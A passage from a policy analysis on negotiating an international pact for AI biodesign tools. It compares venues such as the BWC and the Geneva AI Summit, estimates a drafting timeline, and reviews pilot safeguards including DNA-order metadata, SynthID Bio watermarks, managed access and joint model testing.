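No single organisation could represent all four groups. The Frontier Model Forum, founded by American companies, represents large AI companies. The protein designers who signed the 2024 commitments come closest to representing universities, but each signed personally, and proteins are only part of the field. Start-ups have no obvious representative. NTI foresaw this difficulty in its 2024 white paper, noting that the AI field is much less clearly defined than aviation, where it is fairly clear who makes up the industry.

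Organisers would probably do better to invite four or five people from each group than to look for a single spokesperson, and each group could choose its delegates in its own way. The protein designers could elect theirs from the existing list, and each of the main hosts could send someone. Chinese developers would need their own places, since most of these bodies are Western. The delegates could not commit their colleagues, but they would bring knowledge and an early warning of what their colleagues will refuse to do.

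### Advice, annexes, promises and votes

Advising is the least contentious role. BWC members agreed long ago that experts on their planned science body would act as individuals, not for their governments. In August they were still arguing about what should happen when an expert hides a conflict of interest, and whether to blame the state that nominated the expert. A pact on biodesign tools would face a worse version of this problem, because most people who understand the tools well also build, fund or sell them. Excluding everyone with an interest would leave very few advisers. Organisers could instead publish all advisers' interests beforehand and ask them to leave the room when their own product comes up.

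Drafting a technical annex gives developers more influence. An annex might set out which tests a model must undergo and what the report must contain, and developers who write the tests can choose ones that their own models pass. A sensible precedent is the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel, where independent experts do the technical work while industry and member states observe. A council of elected member states decides what the experts work on. For biodesign tools, an annex group could have as many biosecurity experts as developers, and any government could send a draft back.

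Developers could also sign separate commitments alongside the governments' text, as AI companies did in Seoul. No company could then veto the states' agreement by refusing to sign. How well the commitments work will depend on what makes developers keep them, so funders, journals and hosts should say before the signing which commitments they will require.

Lewis objects to letting non-governmental participants vote, but he doesn't discuss the precedent of the International Labour Organization (ILO). Each ILO member state sends two government delegates, one delegate for employers and one for workers, and each of the four votes separately. The ILO has adopted more than 190 conventions this way, including one in June 2025 on biological hazards at work, which shows that negotiations can produce agreements even when non-governmental delegates vote.

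However, the ILO relies on conditions that don't exist for biodesign tools. Most countries have an employers' federation and trade unions that can name a delegate with some claim to represent others, but it is less clear which laboratory should vote for Chinese or Brazilian tool developers. The ILO also adopts conventions by a two-thirds majority, so no employer has a veto, and a convention binds only the states that later ratify it.

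Lewis is right that governments should keep the vote, since only they can pass the laws a pact would need. His warning applies much less to the other three roles, in which developers can share what they know without being able to block the result.

### What NTI designed, and what it has built

NTI compared seven organisations in its white paper before recommending a structure for its forum on AI and biology. The most powerful was the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which has 193 member countries. Its standards carry the authority of the UN, but each takes about two years on average to produce. Its council gives seats to the states of "chief importance" in air transport, and NTI thought a similar arrangement might give the countries with the most AI development a strong voice without shutting out the rest. The World Institute for Nuclear Security, one of the least formal,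 is a membership organisation that supports people who work with nuclear materials. It neither sets standards nor funds research.

NTI wanted the forum, in its first years, to resemble IBBIS and the World Economic Forum. IBBIS is an independent foundation that develops tools for biosecurity and has a technical consortium of experts to work on particular projects. NTI admired the World Economic Forum, which organises the Davos meetings, for its success at building trust between business and political leaders, the same quality that Lewis distrusts. They disagree less than it seems, because NTI was designing a place to develop safeguards and norms, while Lewis was writing about negotiations between states.

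Companies and the public sector were both to help govern the forum. Temporary working groups would do the technical work and share it with all members. Foundations or governments could fund the forum, with protection against influence from any single funder. NTI hoped the forum would have its own staff within two to three years.

It first met online on 10 and 11 April 2024, with more than 25 participants. NTI reported that they included people from Anthropic and Google DeepMind and experts from China, India, Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States. Two working groups followed, one on safeguards for biodesign tools and the other on assessing risks. Teran's *Risky Business* reports that more than 50 experts attended when NTI convened them.

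NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum* lists the forum's public members, including Weiwen Zhang of Tianjin University, James Diggans of the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience and Brian Tse of Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation. Google DeepMind is the only large AI company on the list, though members could choose to stay off it. The forum publishes statements, recommendations and regular surveys of new capabilities. It has members in the right countries, but it is still an NTI project, and no government has asked it to negotiate anything.

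Its newest part, and the most relevant to a pact, is a group that NTI and Concordia AI started in August 2026 for people in China, the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States who test the biological abilities of AI models. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) explains that two teams can get different scores for the same model because one set its reasoning effort to "high" and the other to "max", and that reports don't always mention the setting. The group plans a shared template for test reports and a common vocabulary. It will also run an exercise in which members apply one test result to the same decisions about releasing a model and then work out why they disagree. A pact that required test reports would need such a template, so the group may end up drafting part of an annex.

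Members attend by invitation, NTI does not publish their names, and nobody may attribute remarks to a person or an employer. Members may discuss only information that is already lawfully public. That rule probably makes it much easier for American and Chinese experts to talk to each other, but it also prevents them from comparing unpublished results, which may be the most worrying. The group won't certify models, audit companies or decide what anyone may release, so governments would have to get that work done elsewhere.

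### Five places to negotiate

As of late November 2026, governments could take a pact to one of four existing venues or arrange a meeting of their own:

| Venue | Who takes part | How it decides | Relevant expertise | Next dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | Nearly 190 member states | Consensus | Biological weapons and arms control; no permanent science body yet | Working group 7–11 December 2026; annual meeting 14–16 December; review conference in 2027, dates not yet set |
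| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All UN members, companies, universities, civil society | Takes no binding decisions; the co-chairs write a summary | AI in general, with a scientific panel of 40 | New York, May 2027 |
| Geneva AI Summit | Governments, international organisations, companies, universities, civil society | Earlier summits produced non-binding declarations that each government chose whether to sign | Depends on the host | 21–22 June 2027 |
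| Network of government AI institutes | Nine countries and the EU | Publishes agreed best practice | Testing AI models | Meets irregularly |
| Stand-alone meeting | Whoever the host invites | Whatever the participants agree beforehand | Chosen for the task | None scheduled |

The BWC has the strongest legal claim to draft the text, but its schedule leaves little room for delay. The annual meeting in December will set the dates of the 2027 review conference, and the next review conference is due in 2032. The working group's chair, Frederico Meyer of Brazil, has suggested finding decisions that the 2027 conference could put into effect immediately, so that members need not wait another five years. A new proposal on biodesign tools would compete for time with everything the group has been trying to finish since 2023.

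Some delegates privately wonder whether a different forum would do better. Richard Guthrie of CBW Events suggests the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of biological weapons. The Protocol has no article on peaceful cooperation, so talks there could avoid the quarrel over export controls. But for the same reason, countries that want help with biotechnology would have little to gain, and a ban on use doesn't suit rules about design. It seems better to ask the BWC's review conference only to confirm, in one sentence, that the treaty's ban covers agents designed with AI, and to leave the rest to another forum.

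The UN dialogue has the widest membership. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports that the first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, drew more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and over 1,000 other organisations. The session produced a summary. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) notes that the dialogue has no authority to turn talk into enforceable commitments and that the United States stayed outside it or on its margins. The dialogue is the closest real example of the seminar Lewis fears, although its organisers never meant it to be a negotiation. Drafters could still use the New York session to hear from countries outside the drafting group.

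Recent talks on autonomous weapons show how much the decision rule matters. In the General Assembly, which decides by vote, 163 states supported a resolution calling for negotiations. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons works by consensus, and its review conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), its members agreed, after more than ten years of discussion, to develop an "instrument" within two years and decide later whether it should be binding. A pact on biodesign tools could also leave its legal status open so that drafting can begin, but governments may then write cautiously throughout because any sentence could become law.

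Geneva's AI summit will have nearly the right mix of people. According to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), its theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and anyone from governments to researchers can join preparatory events in the months before. The Swiss government says sponsors' money will not influence the agenda or the political outcome, a useful rule for any summit that companies help fund. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) puts the cost of the main event at about 6 million Swiss francs.

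A two-day summit is too short for drafting. At six hours a day, the length of BWC sessions, it would have 720 minutes, which gives each of twenty delegations 36 minutes to cover every clause. The Geneva summit is better suited to announcing a negotiation or adopting a one-page text that officials have already agreed on. The United Arab Emirates, which will host the next summit in 2028 according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026), may prefer another subject.

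The government AI institutes know most about testing. In November 2024 they set up the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, since renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network met in San Diego in December 2025 and later in Seoul, and in July 2026 it published a best practice document on the automated testing of language models. Britain's AI Security Institute describes the network's work in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*. A similar document on biodesign tools would make a good annex to the pact.

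China and India don't belong to the network. NIST, the US standards institute, says American participation aims partly to "counter authoritarian influence", so Beijing is unlikely to accept a text simply because the network wrote it. NTI and Concordia AI's group could help by working on the same questions with Chinese experts. NIST is also restarting a task group on chemical and biological security, which could supply drafts on the American side.

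A stand-alone meeting would let its host choose the participants, the subject and the decision rule. In 2024 the US State Department brought 12 countries and the EU to Washington for a summit on AI in the life sciences, with Microsoft, the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative and the US National Academies as co-hosts. Axios' *Global summit blends AI and biotech* describes the meeting as mainly about sharing data, though participants were also expected to discuss safeguards. The summit is evidence that governments and companies will meet on this subject outside the UN. But China was not among the countries named, and a host choosing the participants for a pact could also leave out an important country.

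A stand-alone negotiation still looks like the best choice for a first pact, provided the host is acceptable to both the United States and China. Switzerland, which led the talks on private security companies, is an obvious candidate, and Singapore is another. The meeting would start without staff, a budget or global legitimacy. The host can fund the staff and other expenses, but gaining legitimacy would require opening the pact to any state that wants to join.

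### From an expert paper to a signature

A drafting summit should come last, with most of the text agreed before ministers arrive. The schedule below is an estimate for a short, non-binding text agreed by 15 to 20 governments, with a technical annex and separate commitments by developers. It assumes a host comes forward early in 2027.

| Stage | What happens | Estimated time | Estimated people |
|---|---|---|---|
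| Expert preparation | Experts define the covered tools, list options and record where they disagree | January to June 2027 | 25 to 50 experts part-time, two or three staff |
| Mandate | Willing governments announce what the text will cover and name two chairs | Geneva, June 2027 | One senior official per government |
| First draft | A small team writes the main text; developers start on their own | July to December 2027 | 10 to 15 drafters |
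| Negotiation | Governments meet for three five-day sessions; a separate group writes the annex | 2028 | 40 to 60 delegates, four to six staff |
| Summit | Ministers settle the last disputed passages and sign | Two or three days in early 2029 | The delegates, their ministers and the developers |

The figures for expert preparation are based on the size of NTI's meetings and the roughly five months that the protein designers needed for their commitments. The 15 days of negotiation match the number of days per year that the BWC's members gave their working group, according to the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025). That group spent 50 days on substantive work before its August session and still had not finished, but it has seven topics to cover and ten times as many members.

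The staffing estimate also starts from the BWC. UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention* names three officials for the December session: a secretary, a deputy and a contact for side events. They support a chair and two vice-chairs, and diplomats from seven countries led the small groups that met in August. A pact would serve far fewer governments, but its staff would also have to support developers and an annex group, so the estimate is four to six people.

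Two years and a few months would be quick. Switzerland is taking almost two years just to organise the Geneva summit, which the Swiss Federal Council's *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027* (2025) first proposed on 25 June 2025. The UN dialogue took 22 months from agreement in principle to its first session, and CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* shows that governments spent almost half of that time settling the terms of reference. Three years is therefore at least as likely, and a binding treaty would take longer because it would also need ratification.

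Judging by the AI summits, governments that wanted a text sooner could agree on a one-page political declaration in four to six months and adopt it in Geneva. In it, they could name the risk, promise national screening rules and announce the longer negotiation.

The two chairs could come from one richer and one poorer country, the rule the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) set for the UN's scientific panel on AI. Small delegations cannot follow several groups at once, so the host should run no more than two in parallel and pay for a second delegate where a government can afford only one. Similar support exists under the BWC, where six sponsors, including Kazakhstan and the Philippines, helped bring 33 experts from developing countries to the August session.

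The main text should also open for signature before the annex is complete, so that it does not stall as the WHO's pandemic agreement has. Any promise of training or computing time for poorer countries should go in the main text, so that a late annex cannot delay it.

The annex group would have to keep working after the summit, because new tools will appear almost as soon as the pact is signed. If each revision took two years, as ICAO's usually do, the group's tests would always be at least a generation of models behind. Governments could let the group change test procedures and reporting forms on its own every six months, but require their own approval for any change that brings more tools under the pact.

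## What have pilot projects tested so far?

Several organisations are already testing parts of what an annex might contain, so the annex group could build on their work. A pilot project can show whether a safeguard works, what it costs and whether developers will use it, but not that a state will comply. People join a pilot because they like the idea, while a government with a secret weapons programme would stay out or send scientists who don't know the programme exists.

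Small pilots are also weaker evidence of reliability than they look. If a safeguard never fails in a series of independent trials, statisticians have a rule of thumb for how often it might still fail, at 95% confidence:

highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of trials

If testers send 30 fake applications to the host of a restricted biodesign tool and the host rejects them all, as many as one fake in ten might still get through in normal use. To lower that upper limit to one in a hundred, the testers would need 300 rejections in a row, and their fakes would have to be as convincing as a real attacker's.

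### Telling the DNA supplier where a design came from

The Cambridge meeting that backed NTI's forum in June 2024 also recommended several pilot projects for biodesign tools, according to NTI. Teran reports that one of them was under way by that September. It aimed to develop a standard way to record how a user made a design, and resulted in *A Proposal for Biodesign Metadata Exchange for Use in Biosecurity* (2025), by NTI and Lattice Automation, a company that makes software for biologists.

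Nature contains roughly 10¹² distinct proteins, but a protein of just 200 amino acids has 20²⁰⁰ possible sequences, because each position can hold any of 20 amino acids. An AI tool can therefore easily design a protein that resembles nothing in a DNA supplier's database, and the lack of a match doesn't indicate whether the design is safe or dangerous. The supplier can question the customer, which takes time, or fill the order without knowing whether it is safe.

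Under the proposed standard, the design software would attach a record to the order. Say a biologist designs a gene in one program, adjusts it in another so that bacteria will make the protein more efficiently, and orders it from a supplier. The record would contain the sequence before and after the adjustment, the second program's settings, the user, the dates and the results of any earlier safety check. It could also state what the protein is for. The supplier could then replay the steps to see how a familiar gene came to have an unfamiliar sequence.

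Lattice and NTI offer open-source software for creating, sending and checking these records. They also wrote seven scenarios, including a complicated but harmless history of the kind that ordinary laboratories produce. In *Improving Biosecurity through Metadata Capture*, NTI expects the records to save suppliers time and to reduce both false alarms and missed threats, but it does not present measurements of these effects. When NTI published the proposal, it said that it and Lattice would look for tool developers and DNA suppliers to test the standard with.

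Lattice and NTI assume that nobody has tampered with the software that writes the record. They have to assume something like this, but it means the records are much better for clearing honest customers than for catching liars. A false record might still help investigators later, since it is a written claim they can check. Companies may object that a design's history reveals more about their methods than the sequence does, and a Chinese company may not want to send that history to an American supplier.

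The benefit also depends heavily on how many customers use the standard:

share of checking time saved = share of unfamiliar orders with a record × share of those records that settle the question

Suppose a supplier spends 500 hours a month on unfamiliar orders, and a good record is enough to resolve 80% of them. If every customer sends a record, the supplier saves 400 hours. If one in ten does, it saves 40. In a pilot with hand-picked partners, nearly every customer will send a record, so the savings would be a poor guide to the first few years of real use.

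An earlier NTI project suggests how long the metadata standard might take to develop. NTI's *Common Mechanism to Prevent Illicit Gene Synthesis* describes a working group that began in 2019 to give DNA suppliers cheaper screening software. NTI and the World Economic Forum brought in experts from industry, universities and governments to help develop the software. IBBIS, which launched in 2024, now distributes it, and some commercial suppliers use it. If the metadata standard also takes about five years from its start in 2024, it will be ready around the time of a summit in early 2029.

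### Marking the protein itself

*SynthID Bio* (Kohli, Stutz and colleagues, 30 September 2026) announced Google DeepMind's watermarks for biological designs. The main one works with ProteinMPNN, a widely used program that takes the shape of a protein and chooses amino acids that will fold into it. At many positions, more than one amino acid would work. A secret key biases the program towards some of them, and anyone with the key can later count how often the protein contains the favoured amino acids.

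In a simplified version, half of the amino acids at each position count as matches to the key, so an unmarked protein matches at about half of its positions by chance. A marked protein 100 amino acids long might match at 70 positions. An unmarked one would have that many matches or more only about once in 25,000 times. If the protein has just 20 amino acids, the same 70% is 14 matches, and an unmarked protein reaches that about once in 17 times. Very short proteins are therefore hard to mark, as *Google встроила водяные знаки прямо в структуру белков, созданных ИИ* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, points out. The method also works only with design programs that choose amino acids one at a time.

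SynthID Bio, Google's watermark for AI-designed proteins, has the best laboratory evidence of any technical safeguard here. Help Net Security's *Google’s SynthID Bio can watermark AI-designed protein binders without breaking them* (2026) reports that DeepMind made binders for three targets, including the part of the coronavirus spike that attaches to human cells. For all three, marked designs worked as often and bound as tightly as unmarked ones. Live Science's *Scientists can now 'watermark' AI-generated proteins to deter bioweapon creation* reports that the detector recognised more than 99% of marked proteins and correctly identified 99.9% of unmarked ones as unmarked.

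A second method marks the structures that AlphaFold 3 predicts by shifting atoms very slightly. This could help public databases label AI predictions. DeepMind is also working with the Hie lab, at Stanford and the Arc Institute, to mark a whole phage genome written by Evo 2. In early tests in bacteria, the marked phages still worked, and a technical paper is due. All these results come from the developers, but *Nature* published the main study, and DeepMind is releasing the code and laboratory data so that others can repeat it.

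Users can remove the watermark, as DeepMind acknowledges. Bruce Wittmann, a Microsoft scientist, told Live Science that the methods are "effective but brittle". The watermark would be little help to an investigator tracing a dangerous protein, because a careful criminal would have removed it. Max Brackmann of Switzerland's Spiez Laboratory adds that terrorists may not mind being identified after a successful attack.

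DNA suppliers, however, would mainly use the watermark to clear orders from trusted laboratories, so removing it would only make an order look less trustworthy. The bigger dangers here are a trusted user with bad intentions and an outsider who steals access to a trusted tool, and the watermark doesn't protect against either.

According to the iXBT article, suppliers would check unfamiliar proteins against keys issued to universities and large biotechnology companies. This could go wrong as the keys multiply. Suppose a supplier tries 500 keys on each order, and each key independently has the 0.1% error rate from DeepMind's tests. The chance that an unmarked protein matches at least one of them is:

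1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39

Nearly two in five unmarked orders would look trusted. Suppliers could avoid most of these errors by having the customer name the key to check, or by requiring a much closer match. But the problem would not arise in a pilot with one company and one key.

A laboratory without a key would still go through the slower manual checks. This would be a nuisance for a small start-up, but it would become a diplomatic problem if American suppliers trusted Harvard's key and not Tsinghua's.

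Wittmann thinks the field would have to move towards closed models before watermarks could become standard, because users can change open software. He may be too pessimistic about using watermarks in screening, since laboratories that want their DNA quickly have a reason to leave them in, though nobody knows yet how many would. James Diggans of the DNA maker Twist Bioscience, who gave DeepMind early feedback, calls watermarking "promising", but that is not a commitment to use it.

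*Securing the Language of Life* (Zhang and three co-authors, 2025) describes another method besides DeepMind's. It is a watermark for models that write DNA, designed to carry over into the proteins that the DNA codes for. An annex should therefore specify how well a watermark has to work and how suppliers check it, without naming one company's product.

### Deciding who gets access

NTI's other main pilot for biodesign tools, the managed-access framework by Carter and Butchello, is still a plan. NTI's *Reducing AIxBio Risks* describes it as a "proposed framework" and recommends that developers work out good practice for each part.

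IBBIS already runs something similar for the sensitive data behind *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025). In that study, a team from Microsoft and other organisations exposed a flaw in DNA screening software that Microsoft scientists had discovered two years earlier while preparing for a workshop. Publishing everything might have helped an attacker, but other scientists needed the details to check the work and build better software. The team therefore gave the sensitive material to IBBIS, and *Science* published the paper on that basis.

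The partners sorted the data and software by level of hazard. An applicant tells IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want to do with the material. A committee of biosecurity experts then judges whether the applicant is a real researcher with a relevant project. Successful applicants sign an agreement, which can require secrecy, before they receive anything. The partners also planned to make some of the material public once it is no longer hazardous, and for another trusted organisation to take over if IBBIS closes. A pact would need both provisions, since tools become outdated and small non-profits run out of money.

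Screening applicants for one study's data is easier than screening them for a popular tool, though, because few people need the data and most of them work in a small field where the committee can ask around. Suppose a university group releases a restricted tool and gets 500 applications a year. At two hours each, reviewing them would take 1,000 hours, more than half of a full-time job, not counting appeals. This is another reason to leave the checking to a shared host.

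Negotiators could learn most from how many people apply to IBBIS, which countries they come from, how long they wait and why the committee refuses some of them. Even a quick and careful committee would be a poor model for a pact if it approved nearly every American applicant and hardly any Chinese ones. IBBIS's headquarters in Geneva might make it a more acceptable host than an American laboratory.

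### Comparing tests across borders

In August 2026, NTI and Concordia AI started a group that is more a trial of cooperation than of a safeguard. It will compare published tests and won't test any models itself. SecureBio, an American non-profit, gives it technical advice.

The work plan from NTI separates kinds of study that people often confuse. A capability test measures what a model can do, and a safeguard test measures whether its protections stop harmful requests. An uplift study, like the Boston trial, compares people who have the model with people who don't. This distinction would matter a great deal in a pact. A government might report a good safeguard result, such as a new model refusing every dangerous request in testing. But if the developer then releases the weights, users can strip out the protections, so the capability result is the one that counts.

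A low capability score can also mislead if the test was not sensitive enough to detect the ability or the testers did not get the model's best performance. NTI adds that none of these studies directly measures the risk of an attack, which also depends on who the attacker is and what other obstacles they face.

The group covers general models, biological models and the two used together, so it should have to deal with agents that run biodesign tools for novices. Neither the Boston trial nor the phage experiment tested such agents. The group will have its first real result if evaluators in China, the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States start using the report template that NTI plans.

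Government AI institutes have run tests together. In November 2024, American, British and Singaporean experts led a first joint exercise on Meta's open-weight language model Llama 3.1. They tested its general knowledge, its handling of several languages and how often it made things up about a text it was given. A second exercise in early 2025 covered ten languages. The models' protections tended to be slightly weaker outside English, and people still had to check the automated grading. A third exercise, in mid-2025, tested AI agents on fraud, leaks of private data and cybersecurity.

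All three exercises used general language models, and the institutes wanted to improve their methods more than to rank the models. The American and British institutes have also jointly tested models' biological abilities before release, starting in 2024 with a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Friendly governments therefore already test models together. A pact would need the same kind of exercise on a biodesign tool, with Chinese testers taking part.

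Such an exercise would soon be out of date. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' workshop thought that testing was falling behind what the leading models could do. They thought biology made the problem worse because its data is uncertain and varies from place to place, and because so much laboratory skill is tacit. This is another reason to let the annex group revise its test procedures every six months.

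### A rehearsal in Trieste

BWC members are considering a version of the science advisory body in which experts from any member state would first gather information at an open meeting, and a smaller group would then study it. The InterAcademy Partnership's *Science and Technology Advisory Mechanism for the Biological Weapons Convention* reports on a rehearsal of both steps, focused on AI and biosecurity, that the Partnership ran in coordination with the US National Academies.

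The first meeting took place online in November 2023. The Partnership held the second in Trieste, Italy, on 27 and 28 February 2024, with 38 experts attending and 20 invited observers online. The people running it came from Iran, Argentina, Uganda, Switzerland and the United States, among other countries. The participants heard three briefings, split into two groups to discuss the benefits and dangers of AI, and accepted a preliminary report.

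The organisers, judging their own work, concluded that the two meetings had served their purpose. The result is still impressive, because Iranian and American scientists helped to run a meeting that agreed on a common record in two days, while diplomats from the same two countries have been among those holding up the BWC's working group.

However, the rehearsal left out the hardest part, because the experts did not try to make recommendations. They also met by invitation and under a rule against attributing remarks, whereas governments want to choose the members of a real body and will argue over its conclusions. The Trieste groups repeated many points from the online meeting, although that meeting was supposed to narrow the questions down. The points conflicted on whether AI would close or widen the gap between richer and poorer countries. According to the report, the more hopeful discussion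 had left out the cost of running and maintaining the tools. Advisers to a pact would have to resolve such a disagreement, because it directly affects what poorer countries should get in return for joining.

Two of the participants' suggestions would suit the annex group well. One is a temporary working group on AI protein design, with specialists in viruses, biochemistry and AI. The other is an introductory guide that would give every government the same definitions and examples. The guide could be ready before negotiations start, and small delegations would probably benefit most from it.

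### Funders who set conditions

Asilomar's rules became effective because NIH made them a condition of its grants. The Bio Funders Compact is an attempt to get many funders to do something similar voluntarily, by considering biosafety and biosecurity in the research they support. A similar idea came up earlier, at a London workshop that NTI held in April 2019 for funders, publishers, insurers and scientists. One proposal there was a standard way for researchers to show funders how they manage risks.

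Non-governmental funders from around the world held their second Bio Funders Forum online on 9 May 2025. Later that year, experts at a meeting in Amsterdam suggested using the Compact to oversee research on mirror life (NTI, 2025). A funder could oversee biodesign tools just as easily, by funding a covered model only if its developers test it before release.

The right measure of success is how many grants carry such a condition and how often a funder has withheld money from a group for ignoring it. Signatures alone are weak evidence, as the private security companies showed. Foundations and charities also fund only part of the field. A university group with a government grant may never deal with a member of the Compact, so a pact would need public agencies in the main countries to adopt the same condition.

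### What could go into an annex

| Project | How far it has got | Possible use in a pact | What negotiators need to see first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata standard | Published proposal with open software | Optional record attached to DNA orders | Results with real orders, and companies willing to share design histories |
| SynthID Bio | Laboratory results and open code | Optional way to clear trusted orders | Trials at several suppliers, and fair rules for issuing keys |
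| NTI's managed-access framework | Published proposal | Access levels for the riskiest tools | What it costs a small developer |
| IBBIS's access system | In operation for one study | Procedure for judging applicants | Waiting times and refusals, by country |
| NTI and Concordia AI's group | Started in August 2026 | Template for test reports | Use by evaluators in all four places |
| Joint tests by AI institutes | Three exercises on language models | Procedure for repeating each other's tests | An exercise on a biodesign tool, with China |
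| Trieste trial | Finished in February 2024 | Working method for scientific advisers | A rehearsal that ends in recommendations |
| Bio Funders Compact | Voluntary agreement | Separate pledge by funders, outside the annex | Grants that carry the condition |

The test report template is the best candidate for a first annex. It is cheap to use, reveals few secrets, and would help even if governments never agreed on a capability limit for the tools. The metadata standard could be added as an option once suppliers have tried it. Making either the metadata or the watermark compulsory now would be a mistake, because nobody yet knows how many laboratories would comply or what it would cost them.

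The early partners are also atypical. Diggans, who works at a big supplier that takes screening seriously, belongs to NTI's forum, helped Lattice and NTI with the metadata standard, and commented on DeepMind's watermark. It makes sense to consult him, but a company like his will find a new safeguard much easier to adopt than a supplier with ten employees and no biosecurity staff.

Participants at the Amsterdam meeting thought few safeguards for AI and biology were available, and wanted a "sandbox" where people could develop and test more. American and Chinese laboratories could share one. They would design harmless enzymes and send orders for the DNA to suppliers in both countries, half with a metadata record and half without. If the suppliers now raise false alarms on 5% of such orders and the record would cut that to 3%, the trial would need about 1,500 orders in each half to have an 80%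 chance of detecting the difference. Suppliers screen orders before filling them, so nobody would have to make any DNA, and most of the cost would be staff time. The organisers could record that time separately for large and small laboratories, and count how many of those invited refused to take part.

Tests with harmless enzymes can measure only false alarms. To find out whether suppliers also miss fewer threats, testers would have to use sequences that neither government would want to send to the other. Each country's regulator could run those tests at home and share only the pass rates.
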